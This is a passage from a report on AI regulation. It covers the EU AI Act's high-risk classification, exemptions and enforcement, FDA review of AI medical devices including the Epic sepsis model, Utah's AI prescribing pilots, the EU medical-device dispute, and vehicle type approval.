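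Malta's voluntary AI certificate had no early applicants, which also suggests that voluntary demand is unreliable. Britain's market is much larger and has grown without a legal requirement, but its sales figures do not show how many high-risk systems independent assessors have examined.

Private auditors can examine software, but they cannot decide which systems must be examined, compel a firm to open its records or keep a failed system out of use. Some British authorities can do part of this. The Financial Conduct Authority can make a financial firm commission a report from an outside expert, and the ICO can now compel technical audits. The ICO's power covers almost every sector because most organisations handle personal data, but it exists to enforce data protection law. The ICO's remit largely excludes whether a hiring tool chooses good employees or a school's software judges pupils well.

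## The EU AI Act: which uses are high-risk and who checks them

Unlike Britain, the European Union has a general AI law. The AI Act of 2024 is technology-based in that it applies only to software that counts as AI, but most of its duties on AI systems depend on what the system is for. For example, the Act treats a model as high-risk if it ranks job applicants but not if it uses the same technique to rank films.

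The Act places most obligations on the provider, usually the firm that develops a system or sells it under its own name. For a high-risk system, the provider must manage the risks, use suitable data, keep logs, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and achieve adequate accuracy and security. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has lighter obligations.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, and the Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

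### Two routes to high-risk status

Software must first meet the Act's definition of an AI system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) quotes the definition, which depends largely on whether a machine "infers" from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Commission would exclude, for example, a questionnaire that matches voters to parties by fixed scoring. By the same reasoning, a lender's fixed table of points might fall outside the Act, while a machine-learning model that refuses the same applicants would fall inside it. EU law therefore still has the boundary problem that Ellul and colleagues raised.

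One route to high-risk status covers products regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. AI is high-risk under this route if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product. For example, the Commission counts collision detection in machinery as a safety component, but not music recommendation in a toy, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. This route relies on legislators' earlier decisions, sector by sector, about which products need an outside check.

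The other route covers uses. Annex III lists them under eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if its purpose matches a use on the list. A model that prices life or health insurance for individuals is high-risk, but one that prices car or home insurance is not. The list also includes software that evaluates job candidates, but not software that tracks an employer's reputation among jobseekers.

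The provider defines a system's purpose in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If its own examples promote high-risk uses, it cannot avoid the high-risk label just by forbidding those uses in its terms of service. A customer that gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose can legally become its provider and take on the provider's duties. Adding a human reviewer does not exempt a listed use, because human oversight is one of the duties that come with the label.

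### The exemption for minor tasks

Some software plays a small part in a serious decision. Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system with a listed use if the system meets any one of four conditions. The European Commission gives examples on both sides of each:

| Condition | Could be exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Files visa documents into fixed folders | Labels documents "useful" or "less useful" |
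| Improving finished human work | Flags contradictions in a completed decision | Proposes a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Shows where officials departed from earlier practice, so that a person can review the case | Replaces the earlier decision without proper human review |
| Preparatory task | Finds legal provisions for an official deciding on benefits | Recommends how to decide the claim |

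The exemption covers only uses listed in Annex III, not products under Annex I. When a system meets one of the conditions, the provider does not have to show separately that it is safe, and the Commission accepts that some risk may remain. The Commission wants the conditions read narrowly because they create an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. A provider cannot divide a hiring tool into parts that read, score and sort, then exempt each one, because the Commission would assess the combination as one system.

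A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance, finances, health or likely behaviour. Using people's records to predict who will be a reliable employee is profiling, but sorting them by age or height may not be. The rule protects staff as well as applicants. AI that finds recruiters whose decisions depart from their company's usual pattern could qualify for the exemption, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

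The provider decides for itself whether its system is exempt. It must document its reasoning before it sells the system, and register the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed ending this registration, but Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, rejected the idea, as the law firm Cooley explains. Instead, the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), deleted two items from the registration form, including the summary of why the provider considers the system exempt. A trade union could still learn from the database that a hiring tool's developer had claimed an exemption, and under which condition, but only the authorities could demand the full assessment.

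This arrangement means regulators don't have to examine thousands of trivial tools. But it also lets the firm with the most to gain from an exemption make the first decision on whether it qualifies, and an authority may never review that decision.

### The guidelines and the power to change the list

The Commission had to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, as datalawgy notes, but the draft appeared only on 19 May. The draft is 167 pages long, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The software company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year.

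The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But Secure Privacy expects national authorities to start from the guidelines, so a provider that disagrees with them will need to document its reasons carefully.

The Commission must also review the Annex III list every year. It can add, change or remove uses without a new Act, and can alter the four conditions for exemption. Parliament or the Council can block such a change within three months, or six if either asks for more time. New uses must fall within the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as those already listed. Adding a ninth area would require ordinary legislation.

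The Commission can therefore respond fairly quickly to a new kind of hiring software. It has much less freedom where legislators overlooked a whole field. Automated share trading, for example, is not on the list, and the Commission does not regard buying shares as an essential service. The investment firm in the earlier Maltese example would have no high-risk duties under the Act for its trading model, although a bug in such software cost Knight Capital hundreds of millions of dollars in less than an hour.

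### Five systems

**A film recommender** is not high-risk, because none of the listed uses covers entertainment. It may well profile viewers, but profiling only stops a listed system from using the exemption. This answers part of the Maltese objection to AI laws, because a law can define AI broadly and still leave a film recommender free of heavy duties. If a firm adapted the same engine to target political advertisements at voters, the new system would be high-risk. Ellul and colleagues warned that regulating the engine would treat the two uses alike, but the EU regulates them by purpose.

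AI that scores individuals for a mortgage or consumer loan is high-risk, even when a credit agency produces the score and a separate bank makes the decision. The European Commission excludes systems that assess only companies, and systems for credit it considers inessential, such as holiday loans and borrowing to buy shares. The provider must be able to show that its system is intended only for those purposes.

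A separate system that sets the price of a loan is also outside the listed use. Suppose one model estimates that an applicant has a 14% risk of default, and another uses that figure to set an interest rate of 30%. Only the first model is high-risk, unless the lender integrates them. But an applicant who cannot afford 30% is no better off than one the lender refused. The Commission's rule on combined systems may cover some of these cases.

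A bank might use AI to spot forged payslips in loan applications. Annex III makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud, and the Commission would apply it even if the result later feeds into the credit decision, as long as fraud detection is the main purpose. The exception helps banks act against criminals, but an honest applicant with an unusual payslip could lose a loan because of a system that isn't subject to the high-risk duties. Life and health insurance have no such exception, so a pricing system there remains high-risk even if it includes a fraud feature, although a separate fraud detector falls outside the listed insurance use.

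Software that only arranges the contents of CVs in a searchable database can be exempt from the high-risk category because its task is narrow. If it also scores applicants or suggests a "top 5", it is high-risk, even if the recruiter is free to ignore the ranking. The European Commission considers it enough that the software appreciably influences the decision. A tool that helps candidates improve their own CVs is not high-risk, because the employer does not control it.

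Ellul and colleagues left open whether social media needed a new law or a body with the power to oversee it. Annex III lists AI intended to influence elections or voting, but the Commission would not count a general social media feed that recommends political content, because influencing votes is not its purpose. A chatbot that a party builds to win support for its candidate would count.

The EU instead regulates the feed mainly as part of the activity of running a platform. Under the Digital Services Act, a separate law, very large platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create, and must undergo audits. The EU therefore did both things Ellul and colleagues had suggested, writing a law for the activity and giving the Commission power to enforce it against the largest platforms. A feed can still contain a high-risk system. For example, AI that decides which users see a job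 advertisement, based on their age or background, is on the employment list.

### Malta, South Korea and Colorado

Malta's 2020 legal notice made critical systems eligible for MDIA certification but did not require it, so lead authorities and legislators still had to decide what was high-risk. The MDIA's current recognition framework is also voluntary by default.

The EU Act now applies in Malta, which limits the rules a Maltese authority can add. The Act aims partly to stop member states from imposing their own restrictions on AI. If the MFSA required a certificate only for AI trading systems, a firm might challenge the rule as a national restriction on AI. A requirement for all trading software, whether or not it used AI, would probably be easier to defend. The EU's technology-based law therefore gives national authorities another reason to write activity-based rules.

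South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It puts special duties on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that may significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields, including energy, drinking water, health care, transport, hiring, loan assessment and public services. A business must check in advance whether its system qualifies, and can ask the science ministry to confirm. Such confirmation is more useful to an uncertain firm than general guidelines, but it could give the ministry a lot of work. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so there has been little enforcement to test the category as of late 2026.

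Colorado's 2024 law classed an AI system as high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", meaning one with a significant effect on a person's access to such things as education, work, loans, housing, health care or insurance. Colorado's list included insurance in general, whereas the EU's covers only life and health insurance.

Colorado's 2024 law never took effect. Legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law on automated decision-making, due to start on 1 January 2027. The new law still refers to consequential decisions, but relies more on notices, explanations and human review than on a general duty to prevent discrimination. As of late 2026, neither Colorado nor the EU is enforcing its main duties on these systems, so there is no good evidence about which definition works better.

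### How many systems are high-risk

When it proposed the Act in 2021, the Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. Later attempts to classify real systems suggested that the share could be larger and was hard to determine.

appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, examined 106 business systems in a study published in 2023. It found that 18% were high-risk, 42% were low-risk and 40% were unclear. If all the unclear systems had turned out to be low-risk, the high-risk share would have stayed at 18%. If they had all turned out to be high-risk, it would have reached 58%. Many of the doubtful cases involved critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement or product safety. In an earlier appliedAI survey, about a third of AI start-ups expected their systems to be high-risk.

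These figures do not show how many systems the present law covers. appliedAI chose its 106 systems from business functions, not at random from everything in use. It also worked from drafts of the Act, before legislators settled the final exemption. Start-ups that misunderstood the draft might have overestimated their duties. The 40% is still useful evidence that a list does not automatically give firms certainty. The Commission's many examples should settle some of the doubtful cases, and repeating the study with the final guidelines would show how many.

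### Who checks a system before sale

For almost all the high-risk uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system, declares that it meets the requirements and registers it. The developer of a CV sorter or credit-scoring system, for example, does not need an outside auditor.

Among the listed uses, only biometric systems may need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to check whether products meet legal requirements. The provider can often assess its own biometric system instead if it has fully applied recognised technical standards.

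Products under Annex I follow their own sector's procedure. If a lift manufacturer already needs a notified body, that body also examines the AI. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own goods if they follow approved standards. The European Union confirmed in 2026 that manufacturers can keep this option for products containing high-risk AI if they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements.

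The EU classifies notified bodies by field and by technology. One set of codes covers the product laws and biometric uses. Another distinguishes expert systems, machine learning on different kinds of data, generative AI and newer technologies such as AI agents. A body might therefore be qualified to assess a lift's sensor software but not a system that generates text. Much as in the Maltese approach, a system's use determines whether it needs a check, and its technology helps determine who is competent to do it.

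Under Malta's original scheme, certification was voluntary by default, but every certified system had an outside audit. The EU makes compliance compulsory for every high-risk system but mostly accepts the provider's own evidence, so a deployer that wanted better evidence about a hiring tool would have to ask for an independent audit in its contract.

The amending law does make it easier to test AI for bias. Firms that develop or use AI may now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including artificial data, would not be enough, and they must protect the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. The British retailer in the earlier example might have been afraid to collect such data. A retailer in the EU now has an explicit legal basis for collecting it, but the new provision does not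 require the retailer to run the test.

### Who enforces the rules

After a system goes on sale, market surveillance authorities can investigate it and order corrections. Each country chooses its authorities, but the Act sets some defaults. Product authorities normally oversee AI in the goods they already supervise. Financial supervisors oversee high-risk AI that financial firms provide or use in direct connection with financial services. A country can choose a different authority if it ensures that the two coordinate.

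By September 2025 Ireland had named 15 authorities to share the work, including the Central Bank, the Data Protection Commission and the regulators for medicines and railways, and it planned a central AI office to coordinate them. Malta gave most of the work to the MDIA. An Irish official who investigates a credit model is more likely to understand lending, but Malta can more easily bring scarce software experts together. Ireland's central office could offer some of the same benefit if it has enough technical staff.

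The EU also has its own enforcer, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The amending law gives it sole responsibility for most AI systems built on a general-purpose model that the provider, or another company in the same group, developed. It is also the AI Act's only enforcer for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for several fields, including AI in regulated products, AI in critical infrastructure and AI systems that financial institutions provide for their own services.

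Suppose an AI company builds a CV sorter on its own general-purpose model and sells it to an Irish bank. The AI Office supervises the company, but an Irish authority supervises the bank's use of the tool. That authority would probably not be the Central Bank, because hiring staff is not a financial service. If the bank instead built a credit model to assess its own borrowers, the Central Bank would normally supervise it. If the AI company had bought its model from an unrelated developer, national authorities would supervise the company as well as the bank.

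An Irish authority that suspected a fault in the CV sorter itself could ask the AI Office to act, and the Office would have up to four months to say whether it would. An equality body with evidence of discrimination would have to request the technical documents through the relevant market surveillance authority, although it could still use any powers it had under other laws. The rejected applicant's complaint might therefore pass through three public bodies before anyone examined the software.

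The AI Office can enter business premises, demand access to systems, appoint outside experts and impose fines. It can charge uncooperative firms up to 5% of their average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. It can also recover the costs of its work from firms that break the rules, which is fairer than charging every small developer for checks. A few systems under the AI Office need an outside assessment before sale. The Commission delegates each assessment to a notified body, and the provider pays.

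### The 2026 delay and the machinery exception

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 for products. The amending law moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Union blamed delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. There was a reasonable case for waiting, because a firm cannot easily prove that its system is accurate enough before the standard for doing so is finished.

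The delay also increases the number of older systems that may never have to comply. A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole type and model, not just the copies already sold. A developer that sells a CV sorter to one employer in November 2027 could therefore sell the same design to 500 more in 2028 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Most AI products change often, which should limit the problem, but developers and authorities may disagree about which updates are significant.

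The amending law also shifted more of the regulation of AI to sector laws by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I. Products in Section A must meet the AI Act's requirements as well as those of their sector's law. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, most of the AI Act does not apply directly, and the EU must write similar requirements into the sector's rules.

The manufacturer of an industrial robot will look mainly to machinery law for its duties. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to that law, with a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. One set of rules should be easier to follow than two, and people who know how machines injure workers will decide the details. But the protection depends on the Commission finishing the new requirements on time, and the EU has just postponed the rest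 of the system because other preparations were late.

For products that remain in Section A, including medical devices, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where a product law already gives equivalent or better protection, so that the matching AI Act duty can be limited. The EU also narrowed what counts as a safety component. Software that only improves convenience or efficiency is excluded unless its failure would endanger people. In a lift, AI that detects someone in the doorway would count, but AI that sends lifts to the busiest floors would not, as long as a fault would only make people wait longer.

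### One common list or a decision for each sector

A common list is most valuable where no sector regulator exists. In Britain, no authority can require a check on recruitment software before an employer uses it. The EU list will impose duties on that software in all 27 member states, even if none has a recruitment regulator. The list will also apply whether or not a lead authority notices a danger. In Malta, the financial regulator required audits of crypto-asset firms, but there is little sign that other authorities regularly used the system.

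A common list also benefits developers, because a firm that sells the same hiring tool in Dublin and Valletta needs only one classification. If each national authority decided for itself which uses are high-risk, the firm might face different tests in every country, and a government could attract developers by demanding very little.

The case for letting sector regulators decide is strongest for borderline uses. A regulator that knows insurance might ask why a health insurer's pricing model needs extra care but a car insurer's does not, especially where people need a car to get to work. A financial authority could include trading software, and could cover a dangerous spreadsheet as well as a machine-learning model. It could also change its rules more easily. The MFSA proposed, revised and adopted its rules on systems audits in about two months in 2019, while the EU needed about eight months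 to postpone duties under the AI Act and make other amendments.

Speed can also weaken protection, as it did when the MFSA later dropped the same audits. Removing a use from the Act's high-risk list is harder. The Commission must show that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not reduce overall protection, and Parliament or the Council can object.

The two approaches can work together. A common list can set a minimum for fields such as recruitment, where no one else is likely to act. Regulators with enough expertise can set detailed duties for the activities they oversee and cover software the list omits. The EU already does something like this for products, and the change for machinery takes it further. For the uses in Annex III, the EU has the list but very few independent checks, and a national authority that wants better evidence about a CV sorter will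 usually have to investigate after employers have started using it.

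## Health: medical software and AI prescribing

Companies cannot sell many kinds of medical software in the United States until the FDA has authorised them, whereas in most countries they can sell a hiring tool or a credit model without any outside examination. The FDA does most of the technical checking itself. Its device centre employs engineers, statisticians and physicians as reviewers, has its own research laboratories, and added a digital health unit in 2020. Manufacturers help pay for this work through application fees.

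### When software counts as a device

US law defines a medical device mainly by its intended use. Software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, whether or not it uses AI. The FDA infers this intention from labels, advertising and other claims. A phone app that counts steps for general fitness is not a device, but the same app would probably become one if its maker advertised it as a way to detect early Parkinson's disease.

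In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of health software from the legal definition of a medical device, including some programs that advise doctors. An advisory program is excluded only if it does not analyse medical images or signals and the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendation. A checklist meets the second condition because the doctor can read it, but a learned model with several hundred inputs may fail even if it gives the same advice. The rule does not mention AI, but like the duty to explain a refused loan, it is harder to satisfy with a model that is hard to interpret.

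### Three routes to the market

The FDA exempts most of the lowest-risk devices from review before sale. Other devices usually take one of three routes:

| Route | When a maker uses it | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already legally on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one |
| De Novo classification | The device is new, but its risk is low or moderate | General or special controls can make it reasonably safe and effective |
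| Premarket approval | The device is in the highest risk class | Scientific evidence that this device is safe and effective |

Almost all AI devices come through 510(k) clearance. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* analysed 1,247 of them and found that 1,195 (96%) had taken this route.

Clearance is quicker and cheaper than full approval, which makes sense for a modest improvement to a well-understood product. But it compares a device with its predecessor and often requires no new trial in patients. Suppose a new program misses slightly more lung nodules than the program it was compared with, and the FDA accepts the difference as too small to matter. The second program can then become the benchmark for a third. After several rounds, the newest program could be noticeably worse than the first, although each comparison looked reasonable.

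### Approving updates in advance

A maker normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which is awkward for software that improves with retraining. Congress therefore gave the FDA power in December 2022 to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which covers a range of future updates. According to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor that tracks the agency's work, the FDA issued its current guidance on these plans for AI in August 2025.

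In a plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device.

Suppose a company sells software that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan allows retraining twice a year on images from new scanners. Before each release, the company must test the model on X-rays it has not seen. The model must find at least 92% of collapsed lungs and correctly clear at least 88% of healthy patients, with separate results for each make of scanner. The company can sell a version that scores 94% and 89%, and passes for every scanner, without another application. If a version scores 95% and 84%, the company cannot sell it on the same basis, because it would raise too many false alarms. The company also needs a new authorisation if it wants the software to detect pneumonia.

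Unlike Malta's 2019 guidelines, an FDA plan clearly treats retraining as a change that the maker has to test. But the maker runs the tests. If it tries 50 versions on the same 2,000 X-rays and releases the one with the best score, that score may be partly luck, and the version may do worse in a hospital. The plan therefore needs to control how the maker reuses its test data.

### What is known about the devices

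The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. The agency cleared 6 such devices in 2015 and 295 in 2025. The list is incomplete because the FDA finds devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that, as of September, the list included no device that used generative AI.

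Radiology accounted for 1,104 of the 1,451 devices authorised by the end of 2025, or 76%. A study reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* found little growth in many other specialties that treat large numbers of patients. Radiology suits this kind of review well because a program that looks for one abnormality has a clear task and specialists can label the test images.

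Public evidence on how makers tested their devices is poor. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined the public summaries of 691 devices cleared by July 2023. They found that 323 summaries did not give the study design, 368 did not give the size of the training data and 660 gave no demographic information. Only six reported data from randomised trials, and only three reported outcomes for patients. A hospital therefore often cannot tell from the public record whether a device was tested on patients like its own. Makers may have given the FDA more information in confidence, so the gaps do not prove that the tests were not done.

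Of the same 691 devices, 40 (5.8%) had been recalled, mostly because of software problems. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 devices (6.3%) to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that review before sale missed some faults that ordinary use soon exposed.

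These rates are hard to interpret. A recall can mean either a software correction or removal from the market, and the two studies draw on many of the same devices. Neither rate shows that AI devices are more dangerous than similar devices without AI. The true number of faults is probably higher, because a hospital has to notice an error and connect it with the software before anyone can report it.

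### The Epic sepsis model

Some software that influences treatment never went through FDA review. The best-known example is a model that estimated which patients were developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and was used by hundreds of US hospitals. Epic, a US company that supplies hospitals with electronic patient records, developed it using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

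Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital from 2018 and 2019, and published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. When they compared a patient who developed sepsis with one who did not, the model gave the first a higher score 63% of the time. Epic had reported results of 76% to 83%, and guessing would achieve 50%.

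Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of these (67%) and caught 843. It would have raised alerts for 6,971 stays in all, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Of the 843 patients it caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. An alert would have added little for the others because clinicians had already treated them promptly.

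The study covered one hospital system, and researchers can define the onset of sepsis in different ways. Epic disputed the findings, but released an overhauled version of the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data. The study is therefore a poor guide to the current model. It is still good evidence that a vendor's performance figures may not hold in a new hospital, and that hundreds of hospitals can adopt a model before an outsider publishes a large test of it.

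The FDA had a suitable rule. Intended use would seem to cover software that warns of a deadly condition, but the exclusion for advisory software left this open to dispute. In 2022 the agency gave sepsis alerts as an example of software it regards as a device. It authorised a sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis, in April 2024. In January 2026 it relaxed parts of its policy on advisory software, so the line between advisory software and devices is still changing.

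Models that hospitals build for themselves raise a similar problem. The former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to write a separate framework for AI that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He opposes both leaving these models unregulated and treating them as commercial devices.

### Utah lets AI prescribe

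The FDA regulates medical products, while US states decide who may practise medicine. State prescribing law is activity-based, but it assumes the prescriber is a licensed human. Utah is now relaxing this assumption for particular AI systems as a trial.

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can agree to adjust or suspend a state rule for one company's product for up to 12 months, with two possible extensions. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that oversees the activity, usually the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign the agreement. In the terms used for Malta, the licensing division is the lead authority and the AI office does much of a technology regulator's work.

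The first medical pilot went to Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Patients pay $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. A physician checks the first 250 renewals in each group of drugs before they go out. After that, the AI can send renewals directly to a pharmacy if the office agrees, and physicians check a random sample of about 10%.

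The original agreement required 250 checked renewals in total. If 230 of those had been for blood pressure drugs, the AI could have started renewing antidepressants on its own after no more than 20 checks on antidepressant renewals. The office changed the rule to 250 for each group of drugs. It also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

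Nolla Health's pilot, which began in October 2026, goes further by letting an AI diagnose acne and issue a new prescription, chosen from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions before the patient receives it, reviews the next 400 afterwards, and then checks a weekly sample, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

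Suppose the AI chooses an unsuitable treatment for 1% of patients. The chance that none of them is among the first 100 is about 37% (0.99^100), so a perfect record at that stage would be weak evidence of safety. The chance that all 500 prescriptions are free of such an error is below 1%, so the second stage is much more informative, though by then a patient may already have used the wrong cream. Learning about errors this way is tolerable for acne treatments, because most mistakes are minor and reversible, but it would be much harder to defend for drugs where a single mistake could kill someone.

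### Who checks the Utah systems

Before a pilot starts, the AI office sends the proposal to outside clinicians and consults a working group of the state's Medical Licensing Board. Once the pilot is running, the company's own physician reviews the prescriptions, and the company reports to the office every month. The office must audit participants and says it verifies the key figures.

These checks focus on what the AI prescribes. They measure the system's performance fairly directly, and a physician can judge a prescription without understanding the model. They are less able to show why an error happened or whether an update has introduced a new one. The reviewing physician also works for the company, which may want to reach the next stage quickly. The office plans to have evaluators it has approved review new proposals, both clinically and technically, which would bring Utah's approach closer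 to Malta's use of approved auditors.

The AI office has some of the MDIA's conflict of interest, since its aims include both protecting the public and fostering innovation. The Medical Licensing Board has no role in promoting AI, but it cannot veto a pilot. In a letter on 20 April 2026, it strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic programme, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce acknowledged the next day, in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, but the pilot continued.

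The disagreement is partly about whether renewing a prescription is routine. The office chose renewals first because the task is narrow. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, replied that a prescriber may have to notice side effects, overdue blood tests or an interaction with a new drug. Most renewals may need no change, but prescribers check for the patients whose condition has changed, and an AI that relies on a patient's own answers could miss them.

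The companies remain responsible for harm. Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, and each company must self-insure or buy insurance against malpractice involving AI. These requirements give an injured patient someone to sue, but they do little to detect errors that patients never connect with the software.

A company with Utah's permission could still need the FDA's. Software that diagnoses acne and selects a drug looks like a device under the intended-use test. Its maker could hardly rely on the exclusion for advice to doctors if no doctor sees the advice first. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepts that its agreements leave the FDA's powers intact, but it does not list FDA authorisation among the steps for vetting a pilot.

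### Europe's dispute over medical devices

In the EU, the dispute is over whether a general AI law should apply on top of device law. Two regulations sort medical devices and laboratory tests, such as blood tests, into risk classes, and notified bodies must assess all but the lowest-risk products before sale. The AI Act treats AI in products that need this assessment as high-risk and adds its own requirements from August 2028.

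On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed moving both regulations to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which now lists machinery. Most of the Act would then stop applying directly to the devices they cover. The Commission would have to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under device law, as the law firm Gleiss Lutz explains.

In March 2026, Parliament supported moving medical devices out of Section A of the AI Act, but the Council did not. When they amended the Act in May, they agreed to leave the devices there. The proposal remained in a separate revision of medical device law, and Parliament's health committee voted on that revision on 3 December. The committee's text largely keeps the Commission's version, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing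 companies, warned the same day about exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks. The revision is not yet law, so the devices remain under both the AI Act and device law.

Manufacturers want a single route to market. MedTech Europe, their trade association, argues in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that device law is already rigorous and that a second set of duties adds work without making products safer. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, it gives the example of software that helps pathologists find cancer. The maker must already show that the software is clinically valid and monitor it after sale, so a separate procedure for the AI would repeat the same work.

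Team-NB, the European association of medical notified bodies, weakens part of this argument by pointing out that a single integrated assessment will cover the device and its AI whichever section of the annex applies. Developers would also face the same requirements if the EU copied them into device law. Team-NB is more worried about capacity. Medical notified bodies may need a new designation under the AI Act, and that process might not begin until early 2027. They would then have less than two years to obtain the designation and assess every product.

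Experience supports this concern. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) recounts that few notified bodies were ready when the current device rules took effect, and that the EU repeatedly extended the deadlines to avoid device shortages. A shortage of assessors is a good reason to speed up designation or allow more time, but a weaker reason to remove the duties permanently.

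Doctors, hospitals and consumer groups want the AI Act to keep covering medical devices that contain AI. Their joint letter, CPME's *The AI Act must keep regulating AI-embedded medical devices* (2026), argues that the Act already allows one set of technical documents and one declaration of conformity. It also says that device law has no equivalent to some of the Act's protections, including the duties on organisations that use AI.

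The Epic case shows why the duties on users matter. The model performed worse at Michigan than its developer had reported, and the hospital was best placed to find out. Under the AI Act, a hospital must monitor a high-risk system and assign trained people to oversee it. Device law mainly regulates manufacturers, as Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) points out. Health Action International also warns that patients would have to wait for the Commission to write replacement rules. The AI Act's delay to 2028 has weakened that objection, because patients must now wait under the Act too, although it at least sets a date.

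The German Medical Association (2026) offers a way to resolve much of the dispute. It would prefer to drop the move, but if the move goes ahead, it wants both the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its duties on users copied into device law. This would give manufacturers their single rulebook and preserve hospitals' obligations, so manufacturers have little reason to object if their concern is duplication.

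Other parts of the Commission's proposal could matter as much as the choice of section. It would let a manufacturer agree a change control plan with its notified body, much as manufacturers can with the FDA. It would also reduce notified bodies' checks on low- and medium-risk devices and place some software in lower risk classes. A diagnostic program that fell into the lowest class would no longer need an outside assessment, so it would lose its high-risk status under the AI Act even if medical devices stayed in Section A.

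## Transport: vehicle approval, automated driving and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FDA examines medical devices mostly with its own staff, but transport authorities have for decades relied on other organisations for technical checks. In much of the world, outside laboratories test new car designs for the authority that approves them. In the United States, aircraft manufacturers' own employees do much of the certification work on the regulator's behalf. That arrangement failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

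### How a car design gets approval

Europe, Japan and many other countries use type approval. An authority approves a design once, and the manufacturer can then build any number of identical vehicles. Many of the technical rules are UN Regulations, which come from a 1958 international agreement. According to a revised preamble published by the European Commission (2015), one aim of the agreement is to make it easier for each country to accept vehicles that another country's authority has approved.

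Suppose a manufacturer designs a new braking system. It applies to one country's approval authority and supplies technical documents and a sample vehicle. A technical service, which is a laboratory or inspection body designated by the authority, measures how quickly the vehicle stops and writes a report. The authority considers the report, checks that the factory can keep building vehicles that match the sample, and grants or refuses approval. If it grants approval, other countries that apply the same UN Regulation must accept the brakes without retesting them. The authority continues to check production and can withdraw its approval.

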